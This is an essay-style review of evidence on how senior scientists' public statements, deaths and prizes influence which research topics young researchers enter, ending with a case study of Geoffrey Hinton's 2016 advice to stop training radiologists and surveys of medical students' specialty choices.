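# How messages about risk from senior figures shape which problems young researchers choose

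## How young researchers choose problems, and what a senior figure can change

Problem choice is a researcher's decision about which question to work on next. Scientists make this decision many times, but the early choices matter most. Most newcomers accept what a prospective adviser suggests, according to Physics World, and the first project often sets the course of a career. Together, these decisions shape a field's research portfolio, which is how it divides its people and money among problems and approaches.

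Eminent scientists sometimes comment in public on which problems deserve attention. A senior figure here means a researcher whose standing in a field gives their public statements weight with people who do not know them personally. This excludes the influence of supervisors, who see their students every week and often pay them. A risk message is a public statement that a technology or line of research is dangerous or safe, or that work on its dangers is urgent, premature or hopeless. *Improving Risk Communication* (1989), a report by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, defines the term more broadly to include any statement containing information about risk. It also notes that such messages serve to inform and to influence. A scientist who calls a technology dangerous is usually doing both.

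Framing is how a speaker presents a given set of facts about a problem. A speaker can describe the same machine defect as an extinction threat or as an engineering fault, and a student trained in engineering may see work for themselves only in the second description. Entry is when researchers start working on a topic they have not worked or published on before.

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also includes other technical work to prevent serious harm from AI. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) sort AI safety research into four areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and preparing society for failures and misuse. Their list covers where effort should go, as distinct from the field's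 portfolio, which is where its people and money actually are. The meaning of "alignment" is also unsettled. Scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, current AI systems have, so much of the research aims only at getting AI to behave as intended (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that people who use the term often disagree about what they are trying to align. A call to "work on alignment" could therefore send two students to quite different problems, and a count of newcomers to the field will depend on the definition used.

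### What a student weighs

Scientists rarely discuss openly how they choose problems. *How to choose a good scientific problem* (2009) says the profession expects scientists to work this out alone or by watching their teachers, and warns that many then settle for whatever will get published in a valued journal and lead to a job.

For *Drivers of Research Topic Selection for Engineering Doctoral Students*, Mosyjowski, Daly and Peters (2017) interviewed 53 students at 19 universities. Only 18 had chosen their topic mainly out of interest, although published advice to students tends to stress passion. For 32, the deciding factor was something outside the topic: 10 took what their adviser assigned, 12 found something they liked within limits set by funding or an employer, and 10 chose freely but with an eye to finishing quickly, publishing or making a name. The other three began on an assigned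 project and later moved to one of their own. About half the sample had spent five years or more away from university before the doctorate, and these older students made 13 of the 18 interest-led choices. Of the 26 who had come more or less straight from a first degree, only five chose mainly out of interest.

Money explains much of how young researchers choose problems. Students with fellowships, or whose advisers had spare funds, could follow their curiosity, while students on a grant worked on what the grant paid for. But freedom did not always help. One student whose fellowship allowed any topic still asked the adviser what to work on, explaining, "I don't know how to pick a research project. I'm new at this." Another had two funded options and took the better-defined one on the advice of a friend with a PhD. A third wanted a new field to avoid competing with dozens of established experts.

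Physicists seem to choose in much the same way. In 4gravitons' *Most Academics Don’t Choose Their Specialty* (2026), a physicist turned journalist recalls that applicants for postdoctoral jobs looked for places where they were qualified and had useful contacts. For them, interest in the topic was "at best a distant third".

Importance and curiosity do matter, at least by scientists' own accounts. In the survey behind *Increasing both the public health potential of basic research*, bio-scientists ranked benefit to society's health and the satisfaction of curiosity near the top of their motives, and prestige and money lower. *Research topic choice* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025), a review of theory and evidence, lists the discrepancy between scientists' self-reported motives and their observed behaviour as one of the open gaps in the research. Some of the discrepancy may arise because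 people become interested in their topics after choosing them. One of the engineering students took a project largely because it came with funding, and was full of ideas for it within a day or two. Asked ten years later, that student might well give interest as the reason.

Existing skills limit researchers' choice of problems more as their careers go on. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied US National Institutes of Health calls for applications, which offered money for work on specified topics. It took substantial funding to get a scientist to move even to a slightly different topic. How closely a call resembled a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than how much money it offered. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity was roughly 100 times that of being at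 the 80th. If grants have so little influence on which topics established researchers choose, a speech is unlikely to have more.

Students are a more plausible audience because they have less to abandon, but they also have less freedom to change direction. *Off the beaten path* found that researchers were more likely to enter a new field with each step up the academic hierarchy. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018) found that researchers who switched topics frequently during the first 12 years of their careers tended to have fewer papers and fewer citations per paper. This is only a correlation, and researchers whose first topic failed may switch more, but a cautious student could reasonably take it as a warning.

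### The pull of collaborators

The best-documented social influence on problem choice comes from people a researcher already works with. In *Collaboration and topic switches in science*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2023) followed each of 20 topics in physics, computer science, and biology and medicine over two successive periods. They identified the researchers who published on a topic in the first period, and those researchers' coauthors who had never published on it. They then counted how many of these coauthors first published on the topic in the second period.

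The chance of entering a topic jumped with the first contact and kept rising with further contacts. If each contact had the same independent probability *p* of drawing a colleague in, *k* contacts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In most of the topics the observed figures were higher than this, so contacts seem to reinforce one another. Prominence also helped. In all 20 topics, coauthors of the most productive tenth of authors were more likely to enter than coauthors of the least productive tenth, and ranking authors by the impact of their work gave the same result with a few exceptions.

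Prominent authors' influence had limits even among coauthors, as those who usually wrote with many people drew in a smaller share of them. Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Impactful scientists have higher tendency to involve collaborators in new topics*, examined 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers each. They found that 63% of a scientist's repeat collaborators worked with them on only one topic, against 45% when the team randomly reshuffled the papers within each year. Highly cited scientists did bring more of their collaborators into further topics. These findings may not apply to an audience of thousands who have never met the speaker, which neither team studied. Publication records alone also cannot fully separate social influence from what Venturini and colleagues call selection, the tendency of people with similar interests to become coauthors.

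### Four ways a public statement could alter the choice

Through public statements, senior figures can change what students they don't know believe about a problem and about how other people regard it, but they cannot assign those students topics or pay their stipends.

The simplest way a senior figure can influence students' choice of problems is by giving them information. A student who had never considered that a technology might cause serious harm learns that someone who understands it is worried, and comes to see the problem as more important. This effect should be strongest on people who knew little beforehand and should fade once the warning is common knowledge. A senior figure who calls a danger imaginary or a problem hopeless can put students off in the same way, though not reliably. One engineer in Mosyjowski and colleagues' sample took on a problem partly because a professor had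 doubted that the student could solve it.

A student may believe that a risk is real and still avoid studying it for fear of looking foolish to a hiring committee. The literature reviewed in *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* has long held that peer recognition is a large part of what scientists work for, so an eminent scientist's association with a topic can make it safe for a student to study. Disapproval can also drive researchers away from a topic. Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?* describes a study in which Joanna Kempner and colleagues examined how public criticism of controversial work can affect what scientists choose to study, using 10 pilot and 41 in-depth interviews with researchers at prestigious American departments.

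A student may also treat the statement as a forecast of where jobs and grants will be. Senior figures sit on appointment committees and advise funders, so a student who doesn't share their alarm may still expect it to lead to new posts. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, assume that scientists weigh the rewards of a big new problem against the projects they would have to set aside. If so, expectations about jobs and grants can affect which problems students choose. At this point the message starts to become gatekeeping, which is control over who can enter a topic, exercised through jobs, grants, journals and supervision. When the speaker also runs an institute with vacancies, it is hard to tell whether newcomers were persuaded by the argument or attracted by the salary.

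Finally, a senior figure can name a tractable first problem. Many students accept that something matters but don't know how to begin working on it. A specific question, with a known method and a way to tell success from failure, removes that obstacle. The engineering student's choice of the better-defined project suggests how attractive this is to someone with a thesis to finish. Naming a problem also shifts the portfolio of research, because newcomers will gather around that problem whether or not it is the one that most reduces the risk.

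Each of these routes should produce different evidence. Researchers who respond to information can move into an area before any new funding appears, while those drawn by a forecast of jobs should leave if the jobs do not come. If a named problem attracted the newcomers, their papers should cluster on it and cite the text that proposed it. The effect of respectability is harder to detect, but people who had kept their interest quiet should begin to work on the subject openly.

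### Why the effect is hard to measure

If a famous scientist warns about a risk and the number of researchers entering the topic doubles within three years, the warning may have had little to do with the increase. Something else that changed at the same time, called a confounder, could also explain it. Risk messages usually coincide with at least three confounders.

Scientists tend to speak out after an accident, a discovery or a startling new product. Students can see these events for themselves, so they may be responding to the event rather than the message. Emergencies can also lead researchers to change topics without a senior figure's prompting. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers, several of whom mentioned that malaria researchers had been redeployed to COVID.

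Funding often follows the same event. A government or foundation opens a programme, and students take the positions it pays for. Given how much funding mattered to the engineering students, this alone could account for a large rise in entry. But sometimes the message helped to bring in the money. In that case the funding is part of the message's effect, and an analyst who subtracts it will underestimate the speaker's influence.

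The third confounder is that students who choose to attend a lecture on the dangers of a technology were probably already more inclined than their classmates to work on those dangers. If many of them later do so, the lecture may have persuaded them, hastened a move they would have made anyway, or made no difference.

### Four kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

Natural experiments with matched controls deal best with these difficulties. In a natural experiment, an outside event, such as the sudden death of a leading scientist, changes conditions in some topics but not others. Analysts match each affected topic with similar unaffected ones and compare the changes. Suppose the yearly number of newcomers rises from 100 to 160 in the affected topic and from 100 to 130 in its matched controls. The estimated effect is (160 − 100) − (130 − 100) = 30, rather than the full increase of 60.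 Clean natural experiments on warnings are rare because the subtraction removes growth shared by all the topics but not the effect of a shock specific to one, such as the accident that provoked the warning.

Counts of entrants before and after a message come next. With the numbers above, relying on such a count would mean attributing all 60 extra newcomers to the message. Counts are still useful for checking large claims. If entry hardly changed after a celebrated warning, it is hard to argue that the warning transformed the field. Counts need careful reading because papers appear a year or more after the decision that led to them, established researchers may relabel old work to suit a fashionable topic, and in a growing field the number of newcomers to a topic can rise while the topic's share of all newcomers falls.

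Surveys of stated influence record what people say affected their choice, rather than what their later work shows. They can reach people who considered a topic and stayed out, whom a count of entrants misses. But professed motives can differ from behaviour, as Xiang and colleagues point out, and respondents may not know what would have happened without the message. A large survey with a good sample can still deserve more trust than a crude count, so the order is only a guide.

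Personal testimony is the weakest of the four as a measure of how much a message mattered, because it usually comes from people who stayed and succeeded. 4gravitons notes that the scientists a journalist interviews are mostly survivors. Testimony can still show how a choice came about, and it is most convincing when the reason is unflattering. In *Why and how has the United Kingdom become a high producer of health inequalities research*, a professor with a lifelong concern for social justice admits that the real reason for working so much on the subject was that "the data was good". A questionnaire that listed social justice as a motive would probably have recorded that instead.

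## What happens to a topic when its leading scientist dies or wins a prize

An early death or a major prize changes a leading scientist's place in a topic on a known date. Researchers can't randomly assign eminent scientists to speak or keep silent, so matched comparisons built around these two events are the best large-scale evidence on how much one person can change what strangers work on.

### Entry after a death

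The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea on life scientists in the United States. They started with 12,935 elite scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for large grants, heavy citation, patents, membership of a national academy or early-career awards. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. Their median age at death was 61, and about four in ten died suddenly.

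The hard part was defining a dead scientist's field without letting that scientist's own circle define it. Azoulay and colleagues took every paper from the scientist's last five years on which he or she was last author, the position that life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each one, they used the "related articles" function of PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index, to find papers on similar subject matter, and counted the resulting list as one subfield. The function compares words in titles and abstracts, and subject headings that the library's indexers assign. It does not use data on who cites or works with whom. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who died in 2003, was last author on 12 papers in his last five years, which gave 12 subfields. One, built around a 1998 paper on how budding yeast forms spores, contained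 72 related articles.

The 452 stars who died were associated with 3,076 subfields. These were small, with about 76 papers each on average by the time the star died. Half of the pairs of subfields associated with the same star had no papers in common.

To find controls, the team searched the same journal and year as each source paper for other papers whose last author was an elite scientist still alive. They kept those with similar numbers of authors and citations and a last author within five years of the dead star's age. Herskowitz's yeast paper had ten such matches, including one on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The team drew 31,142 subfields around the matching papers in the same way and gave each the year in which its counterpart's star died. Before the deaths, publication in the two groups followed parallel trends, although the team had not matched on those trends.

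The estimate comes from a model of the expected number of papers *y* in a subfield in a given year:

E[*y*] = exp(β₁ · After + β₂ · After × Treated + effects for the subfield, its age and the calendar year)

"After" equals 1 once the star has died or, for a control, would have died, and "Treated" equals 1 for subfields that lost a star. β₂ therefore measures the change beyond that in the controls, and *e*^β₂ − 1 converts it to a percentage. For people who had written papers with the star, β₂ was −0.232, a fall of 20.7%. For everyone else it was 0.082, a rise of about 8.5%. Neither count includes the star's own papers. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) also fell by about 23% among collaborators and rose by about 12% among the rest.

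Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers to begin with, so total output in the subfield rose by around 5%, though that estimate is too imprecise to count for much. The change was mainly in who did the work. Non-collaborators published about 3.3 papers a year in an average subfield, so their 8.5% increase amounted to only one extra paper every three or four years. Stars had nearly seven subfields on average, which brings the increase to about two papers a year across all of a star's subfields.

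Most of the growth came from people with little or no earlier work in the subfield, although the team had expected the star's rivals to take over. These newcomers took up its central questions but drew on more recent research, much of it from outside the subfield, and relied less on the star's papers. The number of their papers that ended up among the most cited 1% in biomedicine rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise.

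Yet these newcomers did not publish more overall. Their papers in the dead star scientist's subfield replaced work they would have done in other subfields. A warning that draws many recruits to one topic could easily have the same effect, shifting effort from other topics without increasing the total.

Few of the newcomers were beginners. The data cover faculty at American medical schools and holders of NIH grants, so they leave out students who never became either, and only about 1% of the papers were by people publishing for the first time. This limits what the data can show about young researchers. However, some established scientists did change topics when a star died, even though Myers found it very hard to get such scientists to do so with grant money.

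### Eminence, allies and access

The stars themselves could not have produced the result by voting down outsiders' grants and rejecting their papers. Such gatekeeping would be the simplest explanation, but too few of them were in a position to do it. Azoulay and colleagues found that in the five years before death, only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH panel that judges grant applications, and another three had edited a journal.

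The star's eminence seems to have mattered. After the death of a star with above-median citations, outsiders' papers rose by about 13%. For stars below the median, the rise was under 4% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap was wider when the team grouped stars by grant funding, with a rise of 18% for those who had won more and 1% for those who had won less. The team concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge an eminent scientist, even one who did nothing to keep them out.

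Some stars also left behind coauthors who could control access to funding and journals. The team restricted this part of the analysis to the more highly cited stars. They counted the coauthors who had served on NIH panels and calculated the share of the subfield's NIH funding that coauthors held. They couldn't get lists of editors for so many journals over thirty years, so they counted the editorials that coauthors had written, since people who write several editorials are usually editors.

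| What the star's coauthors held | Change in outsiders' papers where they held less | Change where they held more |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on NIH grant panels | +14% | −7.5% |
| Editorial influence at journals | +16% | +9% |
| Share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

In all three comparisons, outsiders came in more readily where the star's allies had less control over money and journals. This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring gatekeeping across many fields at once, but the measurement is rough. Only the difference for grant panels is large relative to its margin of error, and the group with more panel members contains fewer than a tenth of the subfields. Although the deaths were close to random, powerful allies were not randomly distributed across subfields. A subfield whose leaders sit on many panels may also differ in other ways that put outsiders off, such as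 being older or more technical. Azoulay and colleagues therefore describe these results as correlations. They found similar hints that outsiders avoided subfields where researchers all worked on closely related questions or mostly wrote papers with one another, but those differences were not statistically significant.

The explanation also changed between drafts. In a 2015 draft, Azoulay and colleagues reported no sign that the star's accomplishments affected entry, and attributed the barriers entirely to the star's allies. In the published version, the star's eminence was the main deterrent, and allies further limited entry after the star's death. The estimate of about 8% more papers by outsiders barely changed. That estimate is much more secure than the explanation, so anyone who cites the study as proof that powerful cliques keep newcomers out is relying on its weaker finding.

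The data also cannot rule out that some outsiders entered these subfields because funding was available, and not because the leading scientist had stopped deterring them. When a well-funded scientist dies, the laboratory eventually closes and its grants end. Outsiders won more NIH awards in these subfields afterwards, and the money may have been what drew some of them.

It is also unclear whether the stars did harm. A 2018 version of the paper by Azoulay and colleagues suggested that stars tend to hold their position "a bit too long". That judgement does not appear in the published abstract or conclusion, where they describe the consequences for society as ambiguous. Control by a few people may help a young field settle on common methods, and the hope of dominating a field may encourage scientists to take risks early on.

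Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, give some reason to worry about fields that depend heavily on one person. They took 28,504 of the subfields that Azoulay's team had defined and looked for sudden collapses, meaning two-year drops in citations among the most extreme 0.5% of all changes. They found collapses in 4,480 subfields. Collapse was more likely where stars had written a larger share of the papers, where stars' collaborators held more of the NIH funding, and where the people citing the work were socially close to the people producing it. The odds of collapse were 74% higher for subfields one standard deviation below the average on their measure of social spread than for those one standard deviation above it.

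Their leading example is Piero Anversa, whose group reported around the turn of the century that stem cells could regrow damaged heart muscle. Anversa and close collaborators had the kind of direct control that Azoulay's team almost never found. They sat on the editorial boards of major heart journals and on interlocking NIH panels, and Anversa reviewed hundreds of papers for *Circulation Research*, more than anyone else in the period. Other laboratories could not repeat the experiments. Journals eventually retracted more than 30 papers, and the scandal also hurt researchers who had been doing careful work on heart regeneration.

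This was a case of serious misconduct, so it is weak evidence about ordinary stars. The general figures are more relevant to a student's choice. Scientists who published in a subfield just before it collapsed produced fewer papers over the next five and ten years than those who had entered earlier. The late arrivals may have been weaker or more junior from the start, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, following a celebrated figure into a fashionable topic can set back a career, and beginners have few ways to tell whether the fashion will last. Funding is a poor guide, since papers in more than 80% of the collapsed subfields continued to acknowledge new grants after the collapse.

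### Growth after a prize

The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman saw that a prize could attract scientists to a topic or deter them. They might take it as a sign that the topic offers good prospects, or that someone has already done the best work in it. If eminence alone keeps outsiders away, a prize should keep more of them away, because it makes the winner more eminent.

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. Their topics came from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of 172 million publications that sorts papers under headings drawn from Wikipedia. A topic counted as prizewinning if the winner had published at least ten papers on it, some of them before the award. They identified 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines.

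For each of them the team found five topics in the same discipline that had won nothing but had grown at the same pace. The match had to hold in every one of the ten years before the prize, and on six measures:

- papers published
- citations received
- citations to the topic's leading scientists
- scientists continuing to work on the topic
- scientists publishing on it for the first time
- scientists working on it who ranked among the most cited 5% in their discipline

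For each year *t* after the prize, the team measured the gap between a prizewinning topic and its five matches as Δ*ₜ* = log *Yₜ* − log *Ỹₜ*, where *Yₜ* is the figure for the prizewinning topic and *Ỹₜ* is the average for the matches. After ten years the gap for first-time entrants was 0.3129, and since *e*^0.3129 − 1 = 0.367, prizewinning topics were taking in about 37% more newcomers than their matches. At that point they also had 40% more papers, 33% more citations, 47% more star scientists and 55% more people continuing from earlier years. At five years the gaps ranged from 17% to 30%, so much of the growth came in the second five years.

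About 46% of the newcomers after a prize were publishing their first paper, so many of them were young researchers, unlike the established scientists who moved in after a death. This does not mean that prizes especially attract the young, because many students join any growing topic.

The averages also include many topics that showed no advantage after a prize. When Jin and colleagues compared each prizewinning topic with its own five matches, 60% had grown more than their matches and 40% had not. With so many topics, 60% is well above chance.

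Funding might explain why prizewinning topics grew faster, so the team checked the 2,853 topics that had NIH support. Prizewinning topics had no more NIH funding than their matched topics before the award, and their funding stayed flat afterward, yet they still grew faster. The result was the same when the team required every matched topic to have NIH funding too. This check covers only one American agency and a quarter of the topics, so funding from foundations, companies or other governments may still have contributed.

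Growth after a prize varied widely, and the best predictor was how recently the winner had begun working on the topic. An increase of one standard deviation in recency was associated with a 13.8% larger gap in new entrants and a 14.6% larger gap in citations. Topics also grew more after prizes that were confined to one discipline or carried money, though money made little difference once the team controlled for the prize's other features. In Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon finds study*, Uzzi suggests that a prize for recent work leads people to expect the topic to boom.

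But prize committees can also predict which topics will grow. Their members read unpublished manuscripts, hear conference gossip and know which laboratories are hiring, none of which appears in ten years of publication counts. If committees are good at spotting topics that are about to grow, those topics will outgrow their matches whether or not anyone notices the prize. Awards for recent work would then precede the fastest growth because recent work leaves the most to do. Jin and colleagues make no causal claim and call for natural experiments to settle the question.

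The timing gives some support to the sceptical reading. Prizewinning topics began to pull ahead in the year after the award. A paper usually takes longer than that to plan and publish, particularly for a student new to the subject, so the earliest growth probably came from projects already under way. The later widening of the gap is more consistent with the prize influencing students, who would by then have had time to choose the topic, finish their training and recruit others, but a fertile topic could also have kept growing without the prize.

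The way the team linked prizes to topics adds to the uncertainty. There are about four prizewinning topics for every award, and a committee can hardly have meant to honour all of them. Some may have grown because a very productive scientist was working on them rather than because of the prize. The loose linking could also have diluted a stronger effect on the one topic the committee did mean to honour. Some of the 37% is probably due to the prizes' influence and some to the committees' foresight, but nobody knows the proportions.

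The prize study seems to conflict with the study of deaths, in which outsiders entered a subfield after its star died. A difference in scale may explain much of this. Azoulay's subfields held a few dozen papers each, whereas a topic in the prize study was broad enough to have its own Wikipedia page. A student could enter a broad topic because of a famous award and still avoid the narrow questions that the winner's laboratory dominates. Earlier research cited by Jin and colleagues also found that winners tend to move to new topics after a prize, which may leave some room for others. No one has tested these explanations by comparing deaths and prizes in the same set of topics.

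### Staying close to a star

The number of people who enter a topic does not show whether they bring anything new to it. Ten newcomers who all repeat a famous scientist's approach change the mix of research in a field less than three who each try something different.

Kelty, Baten and colleagues (2023), in *Don't follow the leader*, studied this in physics, using abstracts of about 250,000 papers from the American Physical Society's journals. They defined superstars as the top 0.1% of authors by h-index. These 303 people, out of 292,394 authors, had an h-index of at least 21, meaning each had at least 21 papers with at least 21 citations each. They measured innovation by counting the pairs of terms that a paper was the first in the collection to combine. Superstars scored about ten times as high as other authors, though scores on this measure rise with the number of papers a person writes.

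Kelty and colleagues also found that authors who cited superstars in more of their papers wrote on more varied subjects and received more citations. Much of the advantage in citations came from papers written jointly with a superstar. Without those papers, the authors who cited superstars most made fewer new combinations of terms than other authors. Papers by the 10% of authors who cited a given superstar most often were also 8% more similar to one another than papers by the half who cited that superstar least.

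This study comes closer than the others to measuring influence on strangers, since many of these authors would have known the superstar only from print. It is still far from proof, because physicists who work on a popular problem will cite its leading figures and resemble one another whoever those figures are. The paper is also inconsistent about innovation among groups of citers, describing it in one place as declining with closeness to the superstar and in another as modestly higher.

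Kelty and colleagues also compared two kinds of beginner. "Early collaborators" had written at least half the papers of their first five years with a superstar. "Early innovators" had neither worked with superstars nor cited them, and were in the top tenth for innovation over the same five years. The collaborators published more and received more citations, but only when papers written with superstars were included. When those papers were excluded, the innovators published more and received about as many citations. The innovators also remained more innovative throughout their careers, but this result is less impressive because the team had selected them for being innovative and the collaborators for their co-authors. A fairer test would compare beginners who started out equally original, some of whom then joined a superstar.

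For most students, the senior scientist who matters is their own supervisor. In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and students in chemistry, neuroscience and physics to find out how far students benefit from moving away from their mentor's topics. For each pair, they built a network of both people's papers, linking two papers if a later paper cited both. They treated dense clusters in the network as topics, and measured the distance between mentor and student as the average number of steps along the shortest path from one person's papers to the other's.

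In all three disciplines, students who moved a moderate distance from their mentors were cited more than those who stayed very close or went very far. The fitted curve of citations against distance was a quadratic with an inverted-U shape. The team found the same shape when they measured distance by the meaning of the text instead of by citations.

The most successful students often began in topics that were secondary for their mentors. Xing and colleagues called a topic primary if the mentor had devoted more than a median share of papers to it, and secondary otherwise. In chemistry, about 37% of students ended up with more impact than their mentor in the mentor's secondary topics but less in the primary ones. Only about 1% did the reverse. Students who kept writing papers with their mentors after the first five years had less impact in chemistry and neuroscience, while in physics students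 had less impact if they relied too much on the mentor within those five years. Students who worked with the mentor's other collaborators had greater impact in every discipline.

A student who leaves a supervisor's field because a famous figure they don't know has called another problem urgent would be on the far side of this curve. Xing and colleagues suggest two reasons why that might hurt the student: papers that change direction sharply tend to attract fewer citations, and the student loses the mentor's contacts and resources. A student who works on a part of the urgent problem that overlaps with the supervisor's work would lose much less.

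The curve is only a loose guide, though. The analysis of long-term impact covers only people whose careers lasted at least 30 years. It leaves out those whose careers ended sooner because an early move failed, so moving far could reduce impact more than the curve shows. Distance and the other factors in the model together account for only 16% to 20% of the variation in impact. The analysis also measures impact by citations, and someone who moves far to work on a neglected danger may be willing to accept fewer of them.

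### How far a warning resembles a prize

A leading scientist's death changes who works on a topic and who controls access to it, while a prize changes the rewards for working on it. These studies don't isolate the effect of what senior figures say, because none of them compares topics where a senior figure spoke out with similar topics where one kept quiet.

A prize is the nearest equivalent to a public statement, because it shows thousands of strangers that people of high standing think a topic is important, and it pays nothing to anyone in the topic except the winner. Like a statement, a prize is well suited to making a topic respectable and hinting at future jobs, but it gives specialists little new information and rarely gives anyone a problem to start on. The prize study could therefore miss the effects of a warning that revealed an unfamiliar danger or came with a list of problems to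 solve.

A warning may also have less effect than a prize, because an award is a committee's lasting judgement that universities and journals repeat for years, whereas an interview may be forgotten within weeks or contradicted by someone equally eminent. Prizewinning topics took ten years to build a 37% lead in newcomers, and they might have gained part of that lead without the prize. Doubling the entrants to a field within two or three years through a single speech would be a much larger and faster effect than Jin and colleagues found for several hundred of the world's best-known scientific prizes.

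The effect of discouragement is harder to judge, because there is no equivalent of a prize for topics that researchers should leave. The study of deaths offers indirect evidence. If outsiders avoid a subfield merely because a leading scientist works there, they might well avoid one that a leading scientist has publicly called hopeless. The same finding suggests that when a scientist warns of a danger and then leads the research on it, students may come to the subject because of the warning but still avoid the questions that the scientist's own group has claimed.

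A senior figure's allies make it even harder to separate the effect of a message from the effect of the money that follows it. Former students and coauthors sit on the panels that award grants and the committees that make appointments, and they hear the warning too. The clearest test would be a famous scientist telling young people what to do with their careers in a field where that scientist controlled no posts, grants or journals.

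## Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists

In autumn 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. Hinton was a pioneer of deep learning, in which software learns to recognise patterns from very many examples. He thought it obvious that such software would outperform radiologists within five years. According to a slightly paraphrased version of his remarks in the online discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, he added that it might take ten years, but that there were already plenty of radiologists.

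Hinton gave the advice at an event on business and machine learning hosted by the Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme at the University of Toronto. The university's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016) describes a standing ovation for Hinton and two fellow pioneers, Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, who received awards from the premier of Ontario and the mayor of Toronto. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that Hinton was extraordinarily confident and that neither Bengio nor Sutton objected.

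A video of the remark soon went online, and Hinton repeated the point to journalists. A contributor to the radiologists' forum on AuntMinnie, a medical imaging news site, copied out a magazine interview in which Hinton compared radiologists to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character who has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. Hinton had said the same at a hospital, where it "did not go down too well".

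The remark is an unusually good test of a senior figure's influence, because Hinton had no power over careers in radiology. His advice was explicit and dated, and the United States publishes the number of applicants for radiology training every year. The case is an imperfect match for problem choice, because medical students choose a specialty rather than a research question, and Hinton was predicting redundancy rather than harm. Others were predicting it too. The imaging company RT Medical recalls that IBM had shown its Watson system at radiology's main annual meeting in 2015, amid expectations that AI would automate much of the specialty within a few years. A fall in applications after 2016 could therefore be a response to the general excitement about AI rather than to Hinton's advice.

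Gans distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that software would take over reading images and his advice that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do and how many scans patients would need.

### What students said about AI and radiology

The most widely repeated finding is that AI deterred one in six would-be radiologists. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (Gong, Nugent and colleagues, 2019) reports a March 2018 survey of students at all 17 Canadian medical schools, which received 322 replies. Seventy students ranked radiology first. *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?* (Ridley) reports that 84 put it first when asked to rank it again as if AI were not a consideration. The difference of 14 students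 is one-sixth of 84. Some of the 14 may only have moved radiology down to second or third place rather than abandoning it.

Of the 133 students who had radiology among their top three choices, only 29% thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68% thought it would reduce the demand for them.

*Impact of artificial intelligence on US medical students' choice of radiology* (Reeder and Lee, 2022) found almost the same proportion in the United States. Its 463 respondents came from 32 medical schools and answered between February and April 2020, more than three years after Hinton's remark. Ridley's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* reports that 21.4% would have ranked radiology first without AI and 17.7% did so with it, a difference of about 17 people. The share who ranked radiology anywhere fell from about 62% to 55%, so some students dropped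 it altogether.

Surveys with looser questions produced larger numbers. Christian Park and colleagues wrote to radiology interest groups at 32 American medical schools and received 156 replies between November 2017 and April 2018. According to Ridley's *Are U.S. medical students avoiding radiology due to AI?*, 44% said AI had made them less enthusiastic about radiology. That figure is striking because the students had already joined these groups, but a less enthusiastic student may still apply. In the free-text comments, negative remarks (26%) barely outnumbered positive ones (23%).

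For *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology*, Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) surveyed students and received 484 replies from 19 of the country's 34 medical schools. About 49% of respondents agreed that AI made them less likely to consider a career in radiology, and 27% disagreed. This does not show that radiology lost half its recruits, because a student who had always wanted to be a surgeon could agree with the statement without changing any plans.

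Results from other countries vary just as much with the wording of the question. In *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a Spanish survey of 281 students, 10% said they would change their choice of specialty because of AI and another 34% said they might. In *Knowledge and Perceptions of AI Among Medical Students in Morocco*, 56% said they were not inclined to choose specialties that AI would heavily affect. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence-assisted medical imaging education* cites a Swiss survey in which 26% of the students who did not intend to become radiologists gave AI as one of their reasons.

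Only one of the surveys was repeated in the same place. Atalay, Baird and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on Residency Selection by Medical Students*, surveyed all the students at one American institution in 2017 and again in 2021, with response rates of 72% and 54%. In both years, 23% said they would not consider diagnostic radiology because new technology would make it obsolete, more than said so of any other specialty. In the one class that answered both times, the share who expected technology to reduce radiologists' job prospects rose from 50% to 71%, but the share who ruled radiology out rose only from 20% to 23%.

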